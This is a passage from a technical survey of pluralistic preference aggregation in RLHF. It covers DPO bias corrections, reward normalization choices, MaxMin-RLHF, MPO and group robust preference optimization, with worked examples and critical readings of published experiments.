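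A model learns from such pairs how likely one person is to make two given choices. Let $J_1$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person would pick the short answer twice, and $J_2$ the probability that they would pick the short one and then the long one. Then $J_1+J_2$ is the average probability of choosing the short answer, and $J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$ is the variance of that probability across people. Dividing this variance by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2$ gives approximately the variance of the reward gaps.

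If groups A and B are equally large, their average gap is 0.50 in favour of the short answer. A pooled model learns a gap of 0.30. With $J_1=0.424$ and $J_1+J_2=0.575$, the correction raises this to 0.51. The correction won't always come so close to the average, because the approximation drops higher-order terms.

An exact method needs one label from every type on every pair, and it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. On those, the loss is

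$$-\log\sigma\big(|U|\,h\big),$$

where $|U|$ is the number of types and $h$ is the reward gap implied by the policy in favour of the agreed choice. In the example, both groups pick the short answer 23.7% of the time and both pick the long one 8.7% of the time. The ratio is 2.72, whose logarithm is 1, the sum of the two groups' gaps. Dividing by two gives the correct average of 0.5.

This throws away the 68% of pairs on which the groups disagree. Ten types who were all indifferent would agree on only 0.2% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer with unlimited data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data with the average. That uses all the comparisons but takes more training and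 storage.

The experiments support the theory in settings built to satisfy it. In a small simulation, three types wanted responses at different positions on a circle. DPO favoured the middle position, although the policy with the highest average reward favoured the two outer ones. The correction moved DPO towards the outer positions, and the agreement-only loss produced a policy close to the best one.

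The larger test was the HH-RLHF simulation from the first section, run with Llama-3-8B. Training on agreed labels helped DPO as much as it helped the reward model. DPO's agreement with the average reward rose by 4.3 points, from 67.4% to 71.7%, or 368 more test pairs. However, the simulation redrew each pair's labels until all three types agreed, so the method never had to discard any pairs. The test therefore measures the benefit of agreed labels but not the effect of losing the pairs on which the types disagree. Real annotators would not keep answering the same question until they reached a consensus.

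### Subtracting a reference response

Shirali and colleagues' proof covers only rules that use one response's rewards at a time. It doesn't apply to normalizing each group's rewards before combining them, because normalization also uses the group's rewards for other responses. As they note, Borda count falls outside the proof for the same reason, and this is why its ranking depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. Every normalization based on other responses has that weakness to some degree.

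The simplest option is to choose a reference response for each prompt and subtract its reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, did this to combine a helpfulness reward with a harmlessness reward. They maximized

$$\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Each term is the log-probability that the response would beat the reference on quality $i$. The term is nearly linear below the reference and flattens out above it, so a very high score on one quality cannot make up for a poor one on another. For example, one response might beat the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the transformed sum makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely, other things being equal. In Wang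 and colleagues' tests, adding transformed rewards worked better than adding raw rewards at every strength of the KL penalty.

When applied to groups, the method assumes that the reference leaves every group equally well off. This assumption can determine the outcome, since max-min picks whichever of the short and long answers is the reference. A reference that is also a candidate scores zero for every group, so another response can beat it only if every group prefers that response.

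For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before this training and estimated the 85th percentile of their rewards. If the rewards represented groups instead of qualities, a percentile reference would favour whichever group the model already served well. That group's 85th percentile would be high, so its scores relative to the reference would be low and it would count as the worst-off group under max-min. Members could exploit any reference by praising it in their comparisons, which would make every other response look worse for them. An error in measuring one reference would also shift all of a group's scores for that prompt.

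*Helping or Herding?* instead adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which moves the zero point towards the pair's midpoint. A's rewards become 1 and −1, B's become −0.5 and 0.5, and max-min picks the short answer. With two groups and two responses, max-min on these rewards always picks the same response as the average. This method also assumes that the typical pair in the dataset is equally good for both groups, which might not hold if one group wrote most of the prompts.

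Rewards derived from a DPO policy have a fixed zero point because the policy's probabilities must add up to one. When $\beta$ is small, each group's zero is close to the reward of its favourite response. A developer who takes the minimum of these rewards across groups is therefore comparing how far a response falls short of each group's favourite.

### Standardizing and scaling to 0–1

A reference fixes the zero, but the unit still depends on the noise assumption. Standardizing sets both by subtracting a group's mean reward over a set of responses and dividing by the standard deviation. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) standardizes comparison-based scores this way when training coding agents, then limits extreme values with a tanh function. The philosophy paper *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equalizing variance is the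 normalization that most plausibly gives everyone "equal say".

Giving every group equal say assumes that they all have as much at stake in the choice. Rescaling stretches the small reward differences of a group that hardly cares which answer it gets to match those of a group that cares a great deal. It also enlarges errors. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, observed this with rewards that add up a judge model's scores on separate criteria. They used the true labels to rescale the scores so that meeting any criterion was worth the same on average. The share of response sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gap magnified the noise. Capping how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better. A cap on groups would also limit outliers,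 but it would limit a group whose stakes really were unusually large too.

Scaling to 0–1 gives each group's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1:

$$\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}.$$

Scaling everyone's rewards to the same minimum and maximum assumes that everyone's best outcome is equally good for them and everyone's worst equally bad. A forum post, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, describes a variant that fixes the maximum and the mean, which replaces the assumption about worst outcomes with one about average outcomes.

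The results of standardizing and 0–1 scaling both depend on which other responses are in the set. The table shows which response wins under max-min after adding a third response to the short and long answers and normalizing each group's rewards. The third response never wins, but it often determines whether the short or long answer does.

| Third response's reward (A, B) | Standardized | 0–1 | Ranks |
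|---|---|---|---|
| No third response | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| −6, −0.5 | Long | Long | Tie |
| −0.5, −6 | Short | Short | Tie |
| 1, −1 | Short | Short | Short |

A response that A finds terrible widens A's scale and makes the gap between the short and long answers seem small. Anyone who can add responses to the set can weaken a group's influence by including something that offends only that group. Adding many ordinary responses gradually restores the standard deviation, but the range stays wide. Near-duplicates change the mean and standard deviation but not the range. Annotators can also manipulate the scaling by answering at random on matters they care little about, which shrinks their group's rewards on those matters and enlarges the rest.

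### Ranks

Ranking policies separately for each person removes the units of their rewards, so shifting or rescaling anyone's rewards doesn't change the result. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. They then choose the policy whose lowest percentile across people is highest, which is max-min applied to ranks. They prove that some policy reaches at least the 36.7th percentile for everyone, however much people disagree.

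Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated inspector who can check only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards were deliberately put on different scales. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well. Maximizing the sum of rewards gave 0.44 and almost ignored one person. Max-min on raw rewards gave 0.29, and max-min on percentiles gave 0.02. But they scaled each person's results to 0–1 before measuring inequality, which assumes that differences in scale are meaningless. If larger penalties had reflected greater harm, favouring the people with those penalties would have been reasonable.

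Comparing responses by rank treats a given percentile, such as the 80th, as equally good for everyone and ignores the strength of preferences. Ranks are robust to outliers, as the table shows, but the gap between two responses depends on how many others fall between them. In the last row, A places the third response between the short and long answers and B places it last, which is enough to make the short answer win. A group can also gain by ranking the main rival to its favorite response below responses it likes even less, a familiar weakness of voting by rank. For a language model, the developer must estimate percentiles from sampled responses, and with 64 samples, a percentile near the 85th has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

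### Anchoring to ratings

The remaining option is to collect absolute judgements as well as comparisons. *Poolwise* notes that a model trained to predict ratings, unlike one trained on comparisons, pays a penalty for choosing the wrong constant. Fang and colleagues show that two yes-or-no questions per response are enough to recover both the reward and the noise, if the noise follows a normal distribution. Suppose the questions are whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is good, with thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of judgements say yes, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ is the corresponding point on the normal curve, then

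$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With thresholds of 0 and 1, a group that answers yes 69% and 31% of the time has a reward of 0.5 and noise of about 1. Another that answers yes 60% and 40% of the time has the same reward but twice the noise.

This works across groups only if "acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing to everyone. Fang and colleagues did not test that, since their anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. People use rating scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Individual annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed with one another more when making comparisons than when giving ratings.

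*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) warns that people given the same scale may still use it differently, and that averaging then favours those who score with greater magnitude. Under max-min, strict raters benefit instead because they appear worse off, so a group would have a reason to score everything low. The paper suggests that in a task such as translation, examples of correct and incorrect output could give annotators common endpoints. For matters of taste, the developer would first have to know that the examples were equally good or bad for everyone, which is what the ratings were supposed to establish.

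### Defending a stated normalization

Defenders of max-min can accept all of this, because comparisons do determine a max-min ranking once somebody states a zero and a unit. Measuring each group's benefit relative to what it would get from a refusal, for example, is a value judgement that people can examine and dispute, much like the decision to count everyone equally. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that ordinary reward learning already contains such a choice, disguised as a technical detail. Shirali and colleagues also call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

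The reply is sound, but it applies only to a normalization that somebody chose and announced before seeing which response it favoured. Max-min on raw rewards relies on constants left over from training, which nobody could defend as a judgement about fairness. This matters for MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a policy to raise the lowest group reward. A developer can check whether the choice of normalization affects the result by running max-min under several of them. If the same response wins every time, the choice hardly matters for that prompt, but between the short and long answers, the winner depends on the normalization.

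Group robust preference optimization compares the groups' losses, which depend only on reward differences, so the unknown constants in the rewards cancel. The lowest loss any model can reach on a group's labels may still differ between groups.

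## MaxMin-RLHF: raising the lowest group reward

MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy to raise the reward of the worst-off group as high as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues took this goal from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Their method sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each group, then repeatedly trains the policy on the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

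### Sorting annotators into clusters

If the developer already knows each annotator's group, the first stage consists of fitting one reward model per group. Otherwise, the method infers the groups from the comparisons with a form of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing the missing information and refitting the models to that guess:

1. Start with $K$ reward models, one for each cluster.
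2. Assign each annotator $a$ to the cluster whose model gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together:

$$u(a) = \arg\max_k \prod_{i \in a} \sigma\big(r_k(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_k(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

3. Refit each cluster's reward model to its members' comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters settle.

Suppose one model predicts that people choose the concise response 70% of the time and the other predicts 30%. An annotator who chose it 12 times out of 20 joins the first model's cluster, because those choices are about 30 times more likely under the first model than under the second. The assignment is all or nothing, so this annotator belongs to the cluster as fully as someone who chose the concise response every time.

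Sorting people correctly takes several comparisons from each person. Someone who prefers concise responses 70% of the time would land in the wrong cluster 30% of the time after one comparison, 16% after five and 3% after 21. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise comparisons alone can fail to separate hidden groups, and that developers may need three-way comparisons or other richer feedback.

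The developer has to choose the number of clusters, and should base the choice on held-out comparisons from the same annotators, because more clusters can always fit the training comparisons at least as well. People with different preferences share a reward model if there are too few clusters. If there are too many, a handful of people can form their own cluster, which can count as the worst-off group just as a cluster of thousands can.

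The starting models must differ too, because every annotator would fit identical models equally well and nothing would separate the clusters. Even then, EM can settle on a poor grouping, so it makes sense to run it several times and keep the best result. The developer must also put the clusters' rewards on a common scale, as the previous section explained, but the published algorithm has no step for this. Step 3 trains on pooled data within each cluster, so it needs per-annotator normalization for members to count equally.

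### Training on the lowest reward

The second stage looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \Big\{ \min_u \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big\}.$$

In each round, the developer samples responses from the current policy, scores them with every group's reward model and finds the group with the lowest average reward. The developer then updates the policy to increase that group's reward minus the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting how far each update moves the policy. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it does not affect which group is lowest.

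MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over all prompts, so a group with low reward on medical questions but high reward on everything else may never have the lowest average. The method would then do nothing to raise that group's reward on medical questions.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the extreme case of a family of rules for combining rewards. The developer picks a target level that every reward, minus the KL penalty, should reach and trains the policy to get as close as possible. If the target is near the highest achievable minimum, the resulting policy is nearly a max-min policy, but the developer doesn't know that minimum in advance.

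### What the impossibility theorem means

Chakraborty and colleagues justify learning several reward models with what they call an impossibility result. The idea is easiest to see with two groups, $u$ and $j$. Because the pooled probability $p^*$ is a weighted average of the two groups' probabilities, its distance from group $u$'s own probability is

$$|p^* - p_u| = (1-\eta(u))\,|p_j - p_u|.$$

If a minority that provides 10% of the comparisons chooses A 20% of the time and the majority chooses it 80% of the time, the pooled model predicts 74%. That is 54 percentage points from the minority's rate and 6 from the majority's.

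The theorem extends this to the policy. It defines a group's alignment gap as the difference between what the group would get from a policy trained on its own reward and what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled reward, after subtracting the KL penalty from both. As published, the bound is

$$\text{gap} \ge C\,(1-\eta(u))\,\epsilon, \qquad C = \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,D^2\,L_\pi\,\beta^2}.$$

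Here $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive group $u$ is. It is the distance between that group's choice probabilities and those of a reference group $j$, minus the largest such distance for any other group. $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the feature vectors, $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and $L_\pi$ is $1/c$, where every response must have probability at least $c$. The proof also assumes unlimited data, rewards linear in the features, and a single most distinctive group.

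The last step of the proof should square an earlier bound on the distance between reward parameters, $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))/(4D)$, but it squares only the denominator. Squaring the numerator too gives a smaller bound, proportional to $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$. An earlier step drops the constants that make each policy's probabilities add up to one, so adding a constant to a reward wrongly appears to change the policy. The basic conclusion doesn't depend on these steps, because a policy that is optimal for one set of reward differences is not optimal for another.

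The bound also doesn't show how large the gap is. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.3, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-52}$. Since $c$ cannot exceed this probability, the bound is practically zero.

"Impossibility" therefore means only that one reward function fitted to pooled comparisons cannot reproduce the preferences of groups that differ, however much data the developer collects. This is true even when the groups are equal in size, so reweighting does not remove the problem. The result differs from Shirali and colleagues' finding that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward, because knowing who made each comparison can overcome that limit.

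The gap in the theorem is between a shared policy and one made for a single group. If two groups' ideal policies differ, no shared policy can match both, so MaxMin-RLHF can't close the gap for both groups. But the theorem doesn't rule out a single policy that serves every group acceptably, which is what MaxMin-RLHF is designed to produce.

### The experiments

In the first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. The group that supplied 80% of the comparisons preferred positive reviews, and the group that supplied the other 20% preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier made the majority's choices, and review length determined the minority's. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The two preferences did not really conflict, because a review can easily be both positive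 and short, and neither group cared about the other's criterion. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the experiment in *SharedRep-RLHF* and found that the minority needed about 20% of the data to come near parity.

The other experiments used GPT-4 to simulate annotators. To test pooled reward models, Chakraborty and colleagues mixed users who wanted answers an elementary school student could understand with users who wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. The table gives the pooled model's accuracy on each group as one group came to outnumber the other. The last column averages the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

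| Ratio of users | Majority | Minority | Simple average | Weighted by training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss had already occurred at a ratio of 2:1. When two equally consistent groups disagree about a pair, the pooled reward ranks the pair the way the larger group does, even if that group is only slightly larger, and increasing the majority further changes little. A developer could miss the problem because, as the last column shows, the 10:1 model would look as accurate as the 1:1 model on test data with the same mix as the training data.

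The paper tested the full method on Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with three pairs of simulated groups. P1 was the pair just described. In P2, group A wanted concise answers and group B very informative ones. In P3, group A wanted friendly, funny answers and group B unfriendly ones. Each pair had 60 training users, split evenly between the groups, and 20 test users. EM with two clusters placed every user correctly after four iterations. This was an easy test, since two was the right number of clusters and everyone in a group followed the same instruction.

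GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent. In the 10:1 rows, group B was the minority.

| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

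If the judgements are independent, 50 prompts give a standard error of about 7 points for one win rate and about 10 points for the difference between two. The 10.56-point gain for P3B over the 10:1 model is therefore only about one standard error. Group B's average gain over the three pairs was 11.8 points, or about two standard errors of that average.

MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from evenly split users, so its lead over the 10:1 models reflects both the max-min objective and balanced data, which a developer could approximate with importance weights. The 1:1 models are the right comparison, and against them group B's average gain was 4.3 points, less than one standard error. The experiment gives decent evidence that a skewed pool harms the minority, but little evidence that max-min beats balanced pooling.

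The P3 results are also odd because the two win rates add up to 113%. If the two judges had considered only friendliness, a win with one would have been a loss with the other, and the rates would have added up to about 100%. The trained model must therefore have improved in some way that both judges valued, such as general quality.

### Why the lowest group keeps changing

Preferences do conflict in the previous section's example of short and long answers. The short answer gives group A a reward of 2 and group B 0, while the long answer gives A 0 and B 1. A policy that always gives the same answer leaves one group with 0. If the policy gives the short answer with probability $q$, A's expected reward is $2q$ and B's is $1-q$. The lower of the two is highest at $q = 1/3$, where both groups get about 0.67, so the max-min policy mixes the two answers.

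Training does not easily stay there because each update uses only one group's reward. In the table, each update changes the log-odds of the short answer by half the selected group's reward gap, with no KL penalty.

| Updates so far | Chance of short answer | A's reward | B's reward | Next update serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | B |
| 1 | 38% | 0.76 | 0.62 | B |
| 2 | 27% | 0.54 | 0.73 | A |
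| 3 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | B |

The third update returns the policy to its starting point, and the cycle repeats. Smaller updates keep the policy closer to one third, but the final policy still depends on when training stops. A developer should therefore save several checkpoints and compare the lowest group reward at each.

Existing theory offers few guarantees about the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies a related problem, RLHF under constraints, where training raises the weight on any constraint the policy violates. Standard methods for this problem generally guarantee only that the average over all rounds converges, even when the KL penalty gives the objective a single best policy. The paper proposes a modified update whose final policy converges, at least when the policy can be any distribution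 over responses. Averaging is hard with language models because, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out, keeping every past model is impractical for large networks.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relates MaxMin-RLHF to a classical theorem about games in which each player receives several payoffs at once. The theorem would guarantee convergence, but it requires exact best responses and a convex set of targets. PPO with a neural network and a learned value function does not meet these conditions.

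The update can also serve the wrong group because the rewards are estimates. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the original method has no statistical guarantees and calculate how many comparisons a developer needs to identify the lowest group. The number grows with $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in entropy, or spread, between the groups' ideal policies. Halving the difference therefore requires 16 times as many comparisons. The calculation assumes that the group with the lowest reward is always the one whose ideal policy is most spread out. This is not true in general, because adding a constant to a group's reward can change which group is lowest without changing any group's ideal policy.

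With a mixture at $q = 1/3$, members of group A get the answer they want only a third of the time. The policy could choose between short and long answers at random for every prompt, or always give short answers to some prompts and long answers to others, because the objective depends only on averages over prompts. Mixing is unnecessary if a good compromise exists, such as a medium-length answer that gives both groups a reward of 0.8. The policy should then always give that answer. Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate such a compromise with a simulated delivery vehicle, whose max-min route serves two groups of recipients instead of one.

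### MPO: combining trained policies

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), a way to pursue the max-min goal without a joint reinforcement learning run. The developer first trains a separate policy $\pi_k$ for each group, for example with DPO, using the same reference model and $\beta$ each time. MPO then combines these policies.

The method fixes each reward's zero point in the way the previous section described for DPO, so that $r_k = \beta \log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With this choice, the reference model cancels out of each group's objective:

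$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

Raising the lowest objective therefore means finding the policy whose largest divergence from any group's own policy is as small as possible.

To solve this, Wang and colleagues replace the minimum over groups with a minimum over weights $\lambda_k$ that are non-negative and add up to one. A standard theorem lets them swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For any fixed weights, the best policy is then a weighted geometric mean of the groups' policies:

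$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x,\lambda)}\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}, \qquad Z(x,\lambda)=\sum_y \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

The right weights minimize the average of $\log Z(x,\lambda)$ over prompts. The algorithm begins with equal weights. At each step, it samples a prompt and a batch of responses from the reference model (40 in the experiments), estimates the gradient and shifts weight towards the groups that the current mix serves worst. Since the responses come from the reference model, the estimate must divide each product by the response's probability under that model. The derivation includes this division, but the printed algorithm omits it.

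The final weights are the average over all steps. This avoids the difficulty with averaging described above, because the developer averages a few numbers instead of many large networks.

A geometric mean favours responses that every group finds acceptable. Suppose A's policy gives three responses probabilities of 69%, 1% and 30%, and B's gives them 1%, 69% and 30%. With equal weights, MPO's mix gives the third response a probability of 64%, while picking one of the two policies at random would produce it 30% of the time.

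MPO's zero point can also change the outcome. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives the short and long answers equally often, max-min on the original rewards gives the short answer 33% of the time, while MPO gives it 60%. This is because MPO measures each group's shortfall from its own ideal policy, and A's shortfall can be larger because its reward gap is larger.

### How MPO performs and what it costs

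Wang and colleagues first repeated the film-review task with Llama 3.2-3B. The weight on the policy for positive reviews settled at 0.386, and the resulting mix did better on the max-min objective than mixes with six fixed weights between 0 and 1. Ordinary RLHF on the pooled data failed to produce positive reviews, whereas in Chakraborty and colleagues' version it did poorly on brevity.

A larger test used Qwen 2.5-7B, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in place of groups of people. Wang and colleagues compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the three specialized models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the responses against the reference model's. The table gives win rates in per cent, excluding ties.

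| $\beta$ | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum in both settings. At $\beta = 0.1$, its lead was under 2 points, and every method made the model less helpful than before training. At $\beta = 0.5$, MPO led MaxMin-RLHF by 7 points and was the only method to beat the reference model on all three qualities.

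Poor reward models could explain part of the difference between MaxMin-RLHF and MPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method combines preferences. MaxMin-RLHF used three publicly available reward models, which Wang and colleagues standardized, while MPO's policies learned directly from preference comparisons.

At $\beta = 0.1$, the humour policy received almost no weight, because the harmlessness policy already scored well on humour. The same can happen to a group of people. If other groups' policies already give a group a higher reward than the worst-off group receives, that group's own policy has no influence on the mix. But at $\beta = 0.5$, all three policies mattered, and removing any one pushed the reward for its quality below the reference model's.

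Wang and colleagues claim large reductions in computation but give no training times. MaxMin-RLHF has to train $K$ reward models and then run PPO, scoring each response $K$ times, but it produces one model to deploy. MPO replaces this with $K$ DPO runs and a search for weights that takes little compute, but then needs all $K$ policies to generate a response. The policies take up little extra memory if they are small add-ons to one shared network, as in these experiments, but every token still requires a calculation for each policy. For a heavily used model, this extra computation could exceed the amount saved in training. Generation is also only approximate if the developer mixes the policies one token at a time, because the formula applies to the probabilities of whole responses.

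Adding a group to MPO requires training another policy and refitting the weights. MPO also assumes that the developer knows who belongs to which group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes versions of DPO that use EM to infer hidden groups and train a policy for each at the same time. These versions could supply the policies that MPO needs.

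## Group robust preference optimization: lowering the highest group loss

Whereas MaxMin-RLHF optimizes for the group with the lowest reward, group robust preference optimization gives increasing weight during training to the group whose comparisons the model fits worst. Because it compares losses, it doesn't need a common scale for rewards. It also trains the policy directly, without reward models.

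### Group distributionally robust optimization

The method applies an idea from ordinary prediction tasks called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Minimizing the average loss makes sense if future data will contain the same mix of groups as the training data. Group DRO assumes that the mix could change to anything. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is that group's share of the future data, group DRO minimizes the loss under the worst possible mix:

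$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1.$$

For a fixed model, the sum is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. It equals the highest loss when the group with that loss has all the weight. The problem is therefore the same as minimizing $\max_g L_g(\theta)$.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied this objective to large neural networks. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land, so a network could do well on average by relying on the background. The other tasks were to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives worst-group test accuracy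 in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary, default settings | Group DRO, default settings | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With default settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. The networks fitted nearly every training example, so the highest group loss was already close to zero. Importance weights lose their effect in large networks for the same reason. Stopping training early prevented this close fit and let group DRO make a difference. Early stopping made ordinary training worse on birds and hair colour, so the fairest comparison uses each method's best results. By that comparison, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was about 12 to 47 points higher. When both methods were stopped early, its average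 accuracy was up to 3 points lower.

Small groups can also have a low training loss and a high test loss. In one bird classifier, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss before picking the highest. Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group, and the developer tunes $C$. With $C=1$, this adds 0.22 to the loss of a group with 20 examples and 0.11 to the loss of a group with 80.

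### From group losses to a weighted DPO loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the objective to preference data in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They abbreviate their method as GRPO, which more often stands for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose group $g$ supplied $N_g$ comparisons, and let $x_g$ be a prompt with the group's name added. The DPO loss on one comparison with this prompt is $\ell(\pi) = -\log \sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, where $h_\pi$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the chosen response minus the same log ratio for the rejected one.

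Averaging this loss within each group and putting the averages into the group DRO objective gives

$$\min_\pi \max_\alpha \sum_g \alpha_g\, \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\pi).$$

If a developer fixed the $\alpha_g$ in advance, this would be DPO with importance weights and target shares $\alpha_g$. Group robust preference optimization changes the shares during training. A developer could train a reward model the same way by using the Bradley-Terry loss for $\ell$. Ramesh and colleagues start their derivation from that version.

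Group robust preference optimization treats the problem as a game between two players. One chooses the policy to lower the weighted loss, and the other chooses the group weights to raise it. When developers train only the last layer of the language model and the reference policy is uniform, the loss is convex in the parameters. The game then has an equilibrium, a policy and a set of weights that neither player can improve on alone. At the equilibrium, the policy minimizes a DPO loss with fixed weights, and only the groups tied for the highest loss have any weight. Importance weighting could reach the same policy if the developer already knew the right share for each group, so the method is in effect a search for those shares.

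### Why the group's name in the prompt matters

Because the prompt includes the group, the policy can give different groups different responses to the same question. To see how much this matters, suppose the majority supplies 80% of the comparisons for a pair of responses and prefers response A 80% of the time, while the minority prefers A 20% of the time. The table shows the best predictions and losses for a model that can represent any probability.

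| Training | Predicted preference for A | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no group names | 68% for both groups | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Lowest maximum loss, no group names | 50% for both groups | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Either objective, with group names | 80% for the majority, 20% for the minority | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the reward model doesn't take group identity as an input, minimising the highest group loss makes it predict 50% on any single pair where one group leans towards A and another towards B, however strongly either leans. At 50%, every group has the same loss, ln 2, and moving the prediction in either direction raises the loss of one of them. Both responses then get the same reward, so the reward model doesn't push the policy towards either.

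When names are included, the model predicts accurately for both groups, and the choice of objective makes no difference. A completely flexible model with unlimited data could fit each group separately, which would minimize both the average loss and the highest group loss. The group weights therefore matter only because real models share parameters between groups, have limited data and stop training at some point.

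Ramesh and colleagues prove a similar result for the policy step. When the policy sees the group's name, the ordinary RLHF policy already maximizes the lowest group reward, minus the KL penalty, because it gives each group its own best policy. Applying max-min at that stage would add nothing, so they apply it to the loss.

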